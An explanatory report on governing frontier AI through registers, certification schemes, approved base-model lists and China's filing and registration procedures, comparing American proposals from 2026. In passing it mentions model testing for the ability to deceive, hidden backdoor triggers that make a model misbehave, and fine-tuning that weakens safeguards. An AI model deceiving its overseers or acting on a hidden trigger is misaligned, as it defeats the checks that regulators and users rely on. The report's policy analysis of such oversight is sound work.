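# Standardised base models and pre-approved components as a way to govern frontier AI development

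## What does it mean to govern AI through approved base models and components?

Most AI products are built on a model that another organisation trained. A few companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more training large general-purpose models, and thousands of firms adapt those models, combine them with ready-made software and sell the result. Governing AI through approved base models and components means using this dependence as a point of control. A public authority examines the shared parts, then either vouches for them or requires other developers to build on them. The idea has no single agreed version, but parts of it appear in proposals for model registers, certification schemes and licensing regimes. These proposals differ considerably in whom they would bind.

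*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that regulators define a model narrowly, as trained parameters and their architecture. The parameters, or *weights*, are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A *base model* is a large model after its first, general round of training, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The term also covers any released model that others build on. Changing the weights of an existing model produces a *derived model*. A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download, run and modify its weights.

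Users interact with AI systems, which contain more than a model. *Recital 97*, explanatory text from the European Union's AI Act reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes models as "essential components" that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) uses "component" broadly, applying it to models, datasets, benchmark evaluations and services. The term can also cover fine-tuning recipes, safety filters, serving software and the hardware modules that protect cryptographic keys.

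Rough counts suggest that a few firms develop frontier models and many more build on them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier firms at five to ten. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) estimates that thousands of developers modify other people's models, and cites one Microsoft service that grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations with ties to 36 model providers, but that total includes investors, chipmakers and public bodies as well as developers.

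Open-weight models spread further still. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One IBM base model had 146 descendants in a tree of five generations. Eighteen came directly from it, most of them compressed copies, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. *Lineage* is the record of which model descends from which, or a test that establishes it.

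### From raw data to a working product

In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants an assistant that answers patients' questions after they go home, and a small health-software firm builds it. The firm picks a base model from an *approved list*, a register of models or components that an authority allows others to build on. It fine-tunes the model on clinical conversations, buys a safety filter from another vendor to block dangerous advice, and connects a records tool so the assistant can look up a patient's prescriptions.

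The chain starts with data, long before the firm is involved. The base model's developer collects text, images and code, much of it from the web, then removes duplicates and some harmful material. An authority could standardise how developers describe what they collect and remove. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper on what AI oversight could borrow from the US medicines regulator, recommends compulsory documentation of the datasets used for both general training and fine-tuning. An authority could also approve particular datasets, such as a vetted collection of clinical conversations that any health firm could use.

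General training, or pre-training, turns the data into weights over weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can afford this, which makes it a convenient stage for regulatory checks. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require developers to notify regulators before large training runs and to get approval before putting a general-purpose model on the market, arguing that risks most obviously multiply once a model is released.

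Everything later is *post-training*, which includes fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs) and often *distillation* (training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). The original developer post-trains the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and customers then do more. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data and sell the results as assistants for attorneys. Here the provider supplies both the model and the computers for fine-tuning, so it has at least a chance to see what the customer is doing. A firm that downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it entirely on its own machines.

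At this stage, an authority could perhaps approve a recipe consisting of a named dataset, fixed settings and a set of tests to repeat afterwards. Approving only the base model would leave a gap, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it.

The safety filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that screens what patients type and what the assistant answers. It is the easiest component to imagine certifying, with a required detection rate on a standard test. It also shows why the boundary between model and system matters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* notes that Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, which nominally describes a model, includes product-level safety filtering. If an authority tested the model and filter together but the health firm bought only the model, the hospital would run something that the authority never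 examined. The same paper warns that blurred definitions lead to misallocated duties, duplicate compliance work and gaps in enforcement.

Tools and the software around them (scaffolding) let a model search the web, run code or, in the hospital, read a prescription list. Standards for these would cover data formats, logs and permissions, such as whether the assistant may change a record or only read it. The last step is serving, in which the health firm or a cloud company runs the finished assistant on its machines. An authority could approve the version of the serving software and its settings. Some hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a cryptographic statement about which software and weights it is running, which would help an inspector confirm that the approved model is the one answering patients.

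### Four designs, from loose to strict

*Certification* is a formal finding that a stated version of a model or component meets a stated standard for a stated use. Schemes for shared models and components differ in whether they require certification and in what happens to a firm that goes without it.

| Design | Who carries a duty | What the authority checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Whoever releases a model | That the entry is complete and accurate | At release and at each new version |
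| Voluntary certification | Only firms that opt in | The model or component, against a stated standard | Before the firm claims the benefit, and at renewal |
| Duty to build only on approved models | Every builder within the law's scope | The base model, then the builder's choice of it | Before listing, before launch and at inspections |
| One common base model | Every builder within scope, plus the body that maintains the model | The single model, in depth, and whether anyone uses another | Before each release and continuously |

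A simple register blocks nothing, but the health firm can use it to find out who made a model, what the model descends from and perhaps which faults others have reported. Even that would mean new work for many developers, since Laufer and colleagues found a model card for only 67% of the models on Hugging Face.

Voluntary certification depends on firms seeing a benefit in it. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a sceptical commentary, describes one current proposal. Governments would set safety goals, and licensed private bodies known as independent verification organisations would check whether AI systems meet them. Firms that opted in would improve their reputation and, in some cases, gain a degree of protection from liability (a legal safe harbour). The filter vendor in the hospital case might well apply, because a certificate would help it sell to other hospitals.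 A vendor with a poor filter could choose not to apply, and the hospital could still buy from it.

Under a duty to build only on approved models, the health firm breaks the law if it builds on an unlisted one, however thorough its own testing. China's rules for public AI services are the closest national example. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a related scheme that puts the duty on the developer instead. A regulator would certify any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. The process has five phases (ideation, before training, training, demonstrating compliance, and post-deployment), and the developer needs the regulator's approval to complete each one. Certification would cover only the model, not applications or other systems built on it. The health firm would have no duty of its own. The largest new models available to it would already be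 certified, and it could use a smaller one that had never gone through the process.

If there were one common base model, the health firm, its competitors and a bank's chatbot would all be built on it, and examiners could concentrate on that one model. The drawback is *monoculture*, where many systems depend on the same model or component. This can lead to *common-cause failure*, where one defect makes many systems fail together. Neither *Certified Safe* nor the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a single common base model. A milder form of monoculture could still arise without anyone legislating for it, if an approved list held very few entries.

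### Controlling builders and controlling frontier developers

Discussions of these schemes tend to conflate controlling the many firms that build on models with controlling the few that train the most capable ones. A rule can do a lot to achieve one of these aims and almost nothing to achieve the other.

An approved list constrains the health firm because the firm has to build on someone else's model. A company that trains its own frontier model does not have to, so a duty to build on approved models won't affect it unless the law also requires it to submit the new model for approval. If the duty to submit begins at release, a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally before anyone checks it. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, for example, obligations begin when a provider places a general-purpose model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, though models with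 "systemic risk" are meant to remain subject to the relevant duties throughout.

Recent American measures mostly serve the frontier aim. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. These measures apply to the companies that train models, and they limit the health firm's choice of model only when a model is blocked.

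The two aims are connected because builders can undo what frontier developers have done. Williams and colleagues consider three responses: duties on downstream developers (those who modify someone else's model), duties on upstream developers to limit what modification can do, and no new regulation beyond voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They expect upstream duties to be necessary. They are more hesitant about regulating downstream firms directly, because these firms are numerous, varied and often small, and a full set of duties could stifle them. They would reserve such regulation for modifications that raise risk to an unacceptable level. An approved list is attractive because it would place a fairly light burden on these firms. The health firm must show which model it started from, and the expensive examination happens once, upstream. Whether this is enough depends on how much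 the firm can change the model afterwards.

### How the lever differs from other kinds of AI rule

Ball and Ramakrishnan sort AI regulation by what it targets. *Model-based* regulation applies to models with a certain property. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Use-based* regulation applies to certain uses of AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to things such as jobs, insurance or healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording might have covered a small business posting a job advertisement on social media. *Entity-based* regulation, which they prefer for the frontier, applies to companies with certain characteristics. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than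 $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Rules on computing power are usually model-based, with training compute used as a proxy for capability and risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that such rules are appealing because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year, so the burden on everyone else stays low. The paper also suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining the regime. This would control a resource developers need before they can build a model, whereas an approved list applies later, when another firm wants to build on an existing model.

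Approving base models is a model-based approach because the authority examines models, although the duty to use approved models falls on builders. It becomes partly use-based whenever a certificate names a use. For example, an authority might approve a model for drafting discharge letters but not for advising on doses. The approach is barely entity-based unless approval also depends on how the developer runs its business.

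Several objections to model-based rules therefore also apply to an approved list. One is that a threshold can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. An approved list could avoid thresholds by covering every base model, but the authority would then have to handle roughly as many models as Hugging Face hosts. A workable list needs some cut-off, so the authority would again have to find a good proxy to base it on.

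Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare how drugs and banks are regulated. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which makes sense because a drug on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. A bank's products can turn risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so the law supervises the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking. The drug comparison seems to fit open weights better than they allow, because a released file stays the same whatever its maker does. It fits the hospital's assistant much less well, because the filter, the records tool and the serving arrangements can all change after launch.

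If approval attaches to individual models, the authority also has to define how much a model can change before it needs a new approval. The base model's developer may issue a small update, or the health firm may add a month of new conversations to its fine-tuning data. The firm needs to know whether the old approval will still apply before it retrains. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having large developers report major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, however they divide up their models.

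## Who has proposed such schemes, and what would they require?

Legal scholars proposed certifying AI several years before chatbots became popular. In 2016 Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. If a certified system hurt someone, the firms behind it would face only limited liability. Firms that sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would keep some algorithms off the market until it approved them. Like these two, most later proposals would either reward developers who earn a certificate or forbid release without permission. Very few would also restrict which models other firms may build on.

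### A register that users must check

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the mildest proposals, which is for national governments to keep a register of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public. They would report its size, the computing power used to train it, the amount and origin of its training data, the results of their own tests, and the security around its weights, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. They would not need a licence or have to meet any safety standard.

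Users of frontier models would do most of the enforcing. Anyone using a model that had to be registered would have to check that it was. McKernon and colleagues compare this to the duty of American pharmacies to verify that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner, and to the checks that banks run on new customers. The duty is meant to deprive unregistered models of a market without the government having to hire a large inspectorate. To make checking easy, part of the register would be public and searchable, and each model would carry a unique identifier and a recognisable logo. Users who failed to check would pay fines that rose with the scale of use, and developers who failed to register would pay a share of annual turnover or a daily fine. McKernon and colleagues have in mind the makers of phones, search engines and business software, and do not expect governments to prosecute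 ordinary people who chat with an unregistered model.

For the health firm in the hospital example, this would usually mean looking up one identifier. It gets harder if the model isn't on the register, because the firm then has to work out whether the model is above the capability threshold at which the duty applies. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to solve this problem by guaranteeing in contracts with large clients that a model is either registered or exempt. That seems plausible when the firm buys from a commercial supplier, but a firm that downloads open weights usually gets no guarantees.

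The scheme therefore has only part of what an approved list needs. Builders must consult the list, but a model's inclusion is not evidence that it is safe. A government could fix this by adding a safety condition to registration, and McKernon and colleagues mention capability-based licensing among the later rules that a register could support.

### Certificates as a reward

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) develops the voluntary design in most detail. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose one of these bodies, undergo an annual audit and receive a certificate. Certification would protect them from tort claims (private lawsuits over injury or damage) when a customer misuses a model and harms someone else. Developers would lose this protection if they behaved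 recklessly or deceitfully, and it would not cover harm from their own use of their models.

Developers might choose whichever private body is most lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes a collective penalty. If the commission finds a private body negligent and revokes its licence, every developer that body certified loses protection at once, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. It is hard to say whether the threat would work, since a commission might hesitate to strip several major companies of protection on the same day.

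Ball defends the reward by comparing AI with other basic technologies. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers deserve similar treatment because people can use general intelligence for almost anything. A legislature could limit the reward to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, or replace full protection with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Ball concedes that weaker protection might lead some developers to stay out of the scheme.

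The certificate would go to the company, not its models. Ball argues that developers now adjust weights almost weekly, which makes "the model" a poor thing to certify. The health firm would learn that its supplier follows good practices, but would have no assessment of the particular version it had bought. Ball suggests that startups selling agents based on heavily modified models might need their own certifying body. That would bring some builders into the scheme, but only if they chose to join.

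### Permission to train and permission to release

*Certified Safe* is one of the stricter proposals. It describes a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" within the US Department of Energy, drawing on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need five approvals, the most important being permission to train a model and permission to deploy it.

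To get the first, a developer would describe the model's design and data, say exactly how much computing power it plans to use, and show that its safety measures and data centres are adequate. It would also predict how capable the model will be at set points during training. The regulator would examine these predictions most closely, because they determine how strict the precautions must be. If the model turned out more capable than predicted, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and tighten its precautions. In an extreme case, such as a model matching the best existing ones a third of the way through training, an expert board could halt the run.

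While the model trains, the two sides would agree on a list of requirements for release and a set of experiments to test each one. Aviation regulators start from standard rules and add "special conditions" for unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions. *Certified Safe* suggests that a model that can navigate the internet on its own might need to show that it reliably obeys the files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access.

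After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator, with full access to the model, would repeat a sample of them. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a "model deployment card" stating how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment would be illegal. The developer would then have to report incidents, help with periodic tests and admit inspectors. Based on the inspectors' findings, the regulator could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

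A developer that changed its model during certification would have to repeat a large share of the tests. After release, it would have to notify the regulator before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem, but could keep the model in service while some of the tests were under way. Secretly replacing the certified model with another, including one derived from it, would count as illegal deployment.

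*Certified Safe* relies on advance testing to address changes that customers make. If a developer intends to release the weights or sell fine-tuning as a service, testers should consider fine-tuning the model themselves to see what others could make it do. The threshold of 10^26 operations also counts fine-tuning together with general training. Read literally, this could mean that a lightly adapted copy of a certified model needs its own certificate, because its total is already above the threshold. The rest of the scheme suggests otherwise, because it assumes that the applicant trains a model from the start, and it does not regulate downstream applications. A statute would have to specify whether adapted copies need their own certificates.

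*Certified Safe* rates five obstacles as "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without substantial further work. It describes the most threatening as the fact that nobody yet knows how to write a list of requirements that would be enough to make a model safe.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would require separate licences for training a model and for applications. Under *Certified Safe*, the deployment card limits the settings in which the developer may offer its model, but the regulator has no dealings with the health firm. An application licence would let the regulator examine the hospital's assistant itself, but it would also create a much longer queue of applicants, many of them small.

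### Approved weights and a shared project

A stricter idea has circulated on online AI safety forums. It would divide AI into specialised services, each covering one field such as virology or rocketry, and an authority would approve every service. Developers would remove dangerous knowledge from these services or restrict it to users with security clearance. Ordinary language models would connect the services by calling on them when needed. Anyone could build these connecting models, and even release them openly, if their training data contained no deeply specialised knowledge. Approved datasets and cryptographic proofs about training might make it possible to check this. New chips might also be designed to run only the weights of approved models.

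Of the proposals here, this one comes closest to governing AI through approved components, since it would cover datasets, services and weights together. But it is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't specify an agency, thresholds or costs. It acknowledges that governments would have to monitor computing power closely to stop people from working around the rules. The larger difficulty is that the connecting models would have to be fairly weak. Today's leading models combine broad ability with a great deal of specialist knowledge, so developers would have to give up the kind of product they now sell.

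Plans for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the European physics laboratory, whose member countries jointly pay for and manage expensive instruments. The policy researcher Miles Brundage describes one version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A growing group of companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research, and only after that jointly develop one or a few AI systems well beyond human ability. Brundage argues that a single project with a large lead could slow down for safety, which companies in a close race find difficult.

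Such a project could supply a base model to everyone else, although Brundage does not describe it in those terms. In the final step, the project would give the world access to its models. Some users would reach the strongest system remotely, perhaps with usage limits. Others would get weaker versions, including distilled ones, and the project might send some models to secure data centres or publish their weights. A health firm could presumably build its assistant on one of these weaker models.

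Brundage wants the project to become the leading developer over time but does not expect it to replace private companies, and the plan does not require anyone to use the project's models. The plan also leaves open which technology the project would give away and which its members would sell. Those terms would largely determine whether other firms came to depend on the project. If the licence were generous, thousands of builders could adopt its model by default without any legal duty to do so, but they could stay with their existing suppliers if it were expensive.

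### The American proposals of 2026

American interest in frontier regulation rose sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how an administration that had dismissed such risks began to take them seriously. A June executive order called for a programme led by the National Security Agency to test frontier models for offensive hacking ability before release. Participation is voluntary, so the programme is not a licensing system. But that same month, an export-control order in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw another model, Fable 5.

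Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's proposed Advanced AI Framework. The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*, if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A small laboratory would therefore be exempt even if it trained a powerful model.

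Under Anthropic's plan, covered developers would test their models, publish the results along with regular risk reports, and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review. They would also have to protect their weights and training systems against outside attackers and their own staff. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines based on global revenue that rose for repeat offenders. It would need a reason to step in, whereas *Certified Safe* requires permission for every covered release.

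Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a rival plan in July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, it is modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for the ability to deceive. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

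In that second stage the plan would work rather like an approved list. An American builder that wanted a frontier model could choose only among those that had passed, though it could still use any weaker model. The plan would apply to every frontier-class model, from any country and with open or closed weights, and the standards body would not favour one over another. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026.

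Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares both plans with a third from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman proposes a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Those that complied would gain access to frontier models and markets. Axios also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency able to block releases from the first day. In its own summary, Anthropic is more flexible and says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models improve.

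In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Congressman Sam Liccardo (2026) proposes rewarding developers whose models meet the industry's best practices. Under a bill announced in May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would identify those practices for each type of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and the frontier models that meet them. The developer of a qualifying model would receive a safe harbour from liability under state law for that type of risk. CAISI would raise the standard as the best developers improved. Banks, drug companies and other users of AI would stay under their existing regulators.

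Liccardo and Ball both offer protection from lawsuits, but Liccardo would have one public agency, CAISI, certify models, while Ball would have several private bodies compete to certify companies. Liccardo's standard is also relative, so if the whole industry handled some risk badly, the least bad models could still earn protection. Liccardo opposes fixed safety rules because tests of AI models are unreliable, yet CAISI would have to rely partly on such tests to decide which models deserved the safe harbour.

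The most detailed legislative text is the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft. Its main form of approval applies to auditors. CAISI would license independent verification organisations to regularly assess whether each frontier developer was doing enough to prevent catastrophe. Developers would also publish safety frameworks and model cards, and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for those documents, which Bullock thinks would prevent companies from publishing vague ones.

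Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but would not pass it as written. One reason is that it would impose a three-year suspension of state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Another is that the audits lack force. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it is unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate, so a developer might be able to release its model despite a damning audit.

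According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), part of the draft has since become a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its requirements vary with the size of the developer. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

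In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote on the bill in September and for new language on containing models. By mid-September the bill's supporters were appealing to House leaders, and U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced one such appeal on September 16. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

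None of the 2026 proposals would require developers to build on a common model. Most earlier proposals also let developers choose which model to build on, and place duties on whoever trains the model.

| Proposal | What is approved | Who must use it | Penalty or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | AI systems | No one | Limited liability if certified, strict liability if not |
| Tutt | Some algorithms, before sale | No one, but sellers need approval | No sale without approval |
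| McKernon and colleagues | Nothing; developers only register models | Users of frontier models must check the register | Fines for users and developers |
| Ball | The developer's safety and security practices | No one | Protection from tort claims over customer misuse |
| *Certified Safe* | Each large model, before training and before deployment | No one, but developers may deploy only as certified | Fines, suspension or loss of the certificate |
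| *A Narrow Path* | Training and applications, under separate licences | No common model; each activity needs its own licence | No licence, no permission to proceed |
| Forum idea | Specialised services, datasets and weights | Anyone running models on the new chips | Chips refuse unapproved weights |
| Brundage | One or a few jointly built systems | No one | Access to the project's models |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing; the government tests hacking ability | No one | None; participation is voluntary |
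| Anthropic | Nothing in advance; the government may block a model | No one | Blocked release and fines tied to revenue |
| Hassabis | Each frontier model | At first no one; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Access to the US market |
| Liccardo | Models that meet best practice for a type of risk | No one | Safe harbour from state-law liability |
| Great American AI Act draft | Auditors, who then assess developers | Frontier developers must hire a licensed auditor | Penalties for avoiding or obstructing an audit |

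## What happened when China required services to use registered base models?

In early 2024 China told companies which base models they could build on, which none of the American proposals of 2026 would do. The rule appeared in a technical document without legal force, and a draft national standard based on that document left it out eleven weeks later. Chinese regulators now let firms build on any model in principle, but a firm faces a much lighter procedure if it uses a model that the authorities have already reviewed and leaves it unchanged.

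### The filed-model clause

China's system rests on interim measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment for services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, but they leave the criteria vague. On 29 February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Most of the document concerns training data and the content that models generate.

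Clause 6(a) required a provider that based its service on someone else's foundation model to use one "that has been filed with the main oversight department". *Filing* is the full official review of a model-based service, and the authorities publish a list of the services that complete it. "Foundation model" is TC260's term for a base model, and its definition set no minimum size, so the clause applied to small open-weight models as well as large commercial ones.

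The list did not include American open-weight models. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, warned that many Chinese start-ups then relied on Meta's Llama 2 and would suffer if regulators enforced the clause. TC260-003 was not legally binding, but it was the only detailed official guide to the security assessment, and Geopolitechs expected firms to treat it much like law. Research use was exempt.

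Geopolitechs also suspected that officials may have wanted to encourage "sovereign" models because China had already suffered from its dependence on American semiconductors. The organisations that drafted TC260-003 included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu and SenseTime, which sell their own models and would have gained if free foreign ones had disappeared from the market. That doesn't show that any of them asked for the clause.

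Russia has since made the preference for domestic models explicit. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, describes a bill that the lower house of Russia's parliament passed in July 2026. The bill defines "sovereign" base models, which Russian developers control throughout their life cycle, and "national" ones, which may include parts of foreign open models. It offers state support to developers of both kinds.

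### How the clause disappeared

China's standards agencies released the draft national standard for comment on 17 May 2024. The chapter on model safety in *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024) no longer mentions filed foundation models. It opens instead with rules on training, including regular security audits of the code and software frameworks that a provider uses.

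*What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) called this the most significant change in the draft. It concluded that firms could now fine-tune open models such as Llama 3 and offer the results to the public. It said that "substantial questioning" of the restriction by China's AI industry and many experts had led regulators to see the problem and make the change.

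This explanation is the newsletter's interpretation, not an official statement. It fits the timing, and the drafting group did revise the standard in response to feedback received by mid-May. But regulators may also have decided they did not need the clause. A firm that fine-tunes Llama and offers it to the public must still put the service through a full review, so the authorities can examine what users will encounter.

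The clause did not return in the final version, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so compliance is formally optional, although one of the standard's stated purposes is to support filing and registration.

Under the final standard, providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and fix any they find. They must also check open-source frameworks for vulnerabilities. A firm that builds on a foreign model therefore has to look for these defects itself, whereas the 2024 clause would have ruled the model out because it was unregistered. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a note to its translation of the standard,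 doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The strict rule provides very little evidence about how a mandatory list works in practice, because it had no legal force and firms had less than three months to adapt before the draft signalled a retreat. It does suggest that such a list is hard to sustain when it excludes models that many firms already use. The same clause might meet less resistance now that Chinese developers release strong open models of their own. Merits & Tree's digest reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

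### Why it still pays to use a filed model

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, handles filings, while its local offices handle *registration*, a lighter procedure for applications that directly call a filed model. The CAC's latest official notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), repeats this division. It also requires applications already on the market to display the name of the model they use, with either the model's filing number or the application's registration number.

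Which of the two procedures applies matters a great deal to builders. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) specifies which technical choices lead to each one, though it comes from AppInChina, which sells compliance services to foreign firms and so has an interest in presenting the process as complicated.

Suppose the health firm from the hospital example operates in China and wants to use the lighter procedure. It rents access to a filed model through the provider's programming interface and does not change the weights. It can still write its own instructions for the model, design the user interface and add a safety filter. It then applies to the internet regulator's office in its province. The application typically includes the model's exact name and filing number, the contract with its provider, a description of how patients' data moves through the system, safety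 test results, and a working account officials can use to try the assistant. If the application succeeds, the firm receives its own number and displays it to patients.

Hospitals have already registered services built on registered base models. Sabio's list of registrations from May and June 2026 includes applications from Gansu Provincial Hospital of Traditional Chinese Medicine and Jiangsu Province Hospital, along with a municipal hotline, an insurer's assistant and a dictionary. A tool used only by hospital staff would generally need neither procedure, because the rules apply to services for the public.

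Registration may still be enough when the assistant uses the records tool to add a patient's prescriptions to the model's input, because the model's weights stay the same. But the added information can change what the assistant tells patients, and Sabio advises firms to ask the local office before relying on the lighter procedure.

If the firm fine-tunes the model on clinical conversations, it changes the weights, so it will probably need full filing. Officials will want evidence showing where the conversations came from, whether the firm had the right to use them, and how staff labelled them. Under the final standard, the firm also needs separate consent from each person whose sensitive personal information appears in the training data. Getting consent for several thousand medical conversations could take longer than the fine-tuning. The provincial office reviews the application first, and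 national officials then review it.

The firm would probably also need full filing if it downloaded an open-weight model and ran it unchanged on its own servers. The same applies to a foreign model that has never completed filing. A firm can therefore now use Llama, but it has to go through the whole review. Sabio does not exempt Chinese open-weight models from this, so the present system most benefits companies that sell online access to a filed model.

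| What the health firm does | Likely procedure |
|---|---|
| Calls a filed model unchanged, with its own instructions and filter | Registration |
| Also feeds patient records to the unchanged model | Possibly registration; the local office decides |
| Fine-tunes the model on clinical conversations | Full filing |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own servers | Full filing |
| Calls a foreign model that has not completed filing | Full filing; registration is unavailable |
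| Offers the tool only to its own employees | Generally neither |

This arrangement partly closes the gap that fine-tuning leaves when an authority approves only the base model, because a firm that changes the weights can no longer rely on the earlier review. Even if the weights stay unchanged, the model's filing doesn't cover the whole application. The health firm still needs its own content controls, privacy protections and complaint channel. The final standard also calls for extra protection in medical information services, appropriate to the risk, whichever procedure the firm follows.

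The system is less clear about updates by the model's own developer. The standard requires providers to have a mechanism for repeating their in-house safety assessments after "important" updates, but it does not define "important". Sabio advises builders to check that the version they are buying has completed filing and that the filing is still current. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported a change to the filing details of only one service, when more than 1,100 were on the list. Developers surely updated more than one model in those two months, so most updates presumably go through without any public change to the filing.

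### How the list has grown

Both procedures have expanded quickly. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), China had 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, and 446 of the filings and 330 of the registrations were new that year. The totals for February 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), those for June from Sabio, and those for October from the Cyberspace Administration of China. The figures for 2024 and August 2026 are calculated by subtraction.

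| At the end of | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

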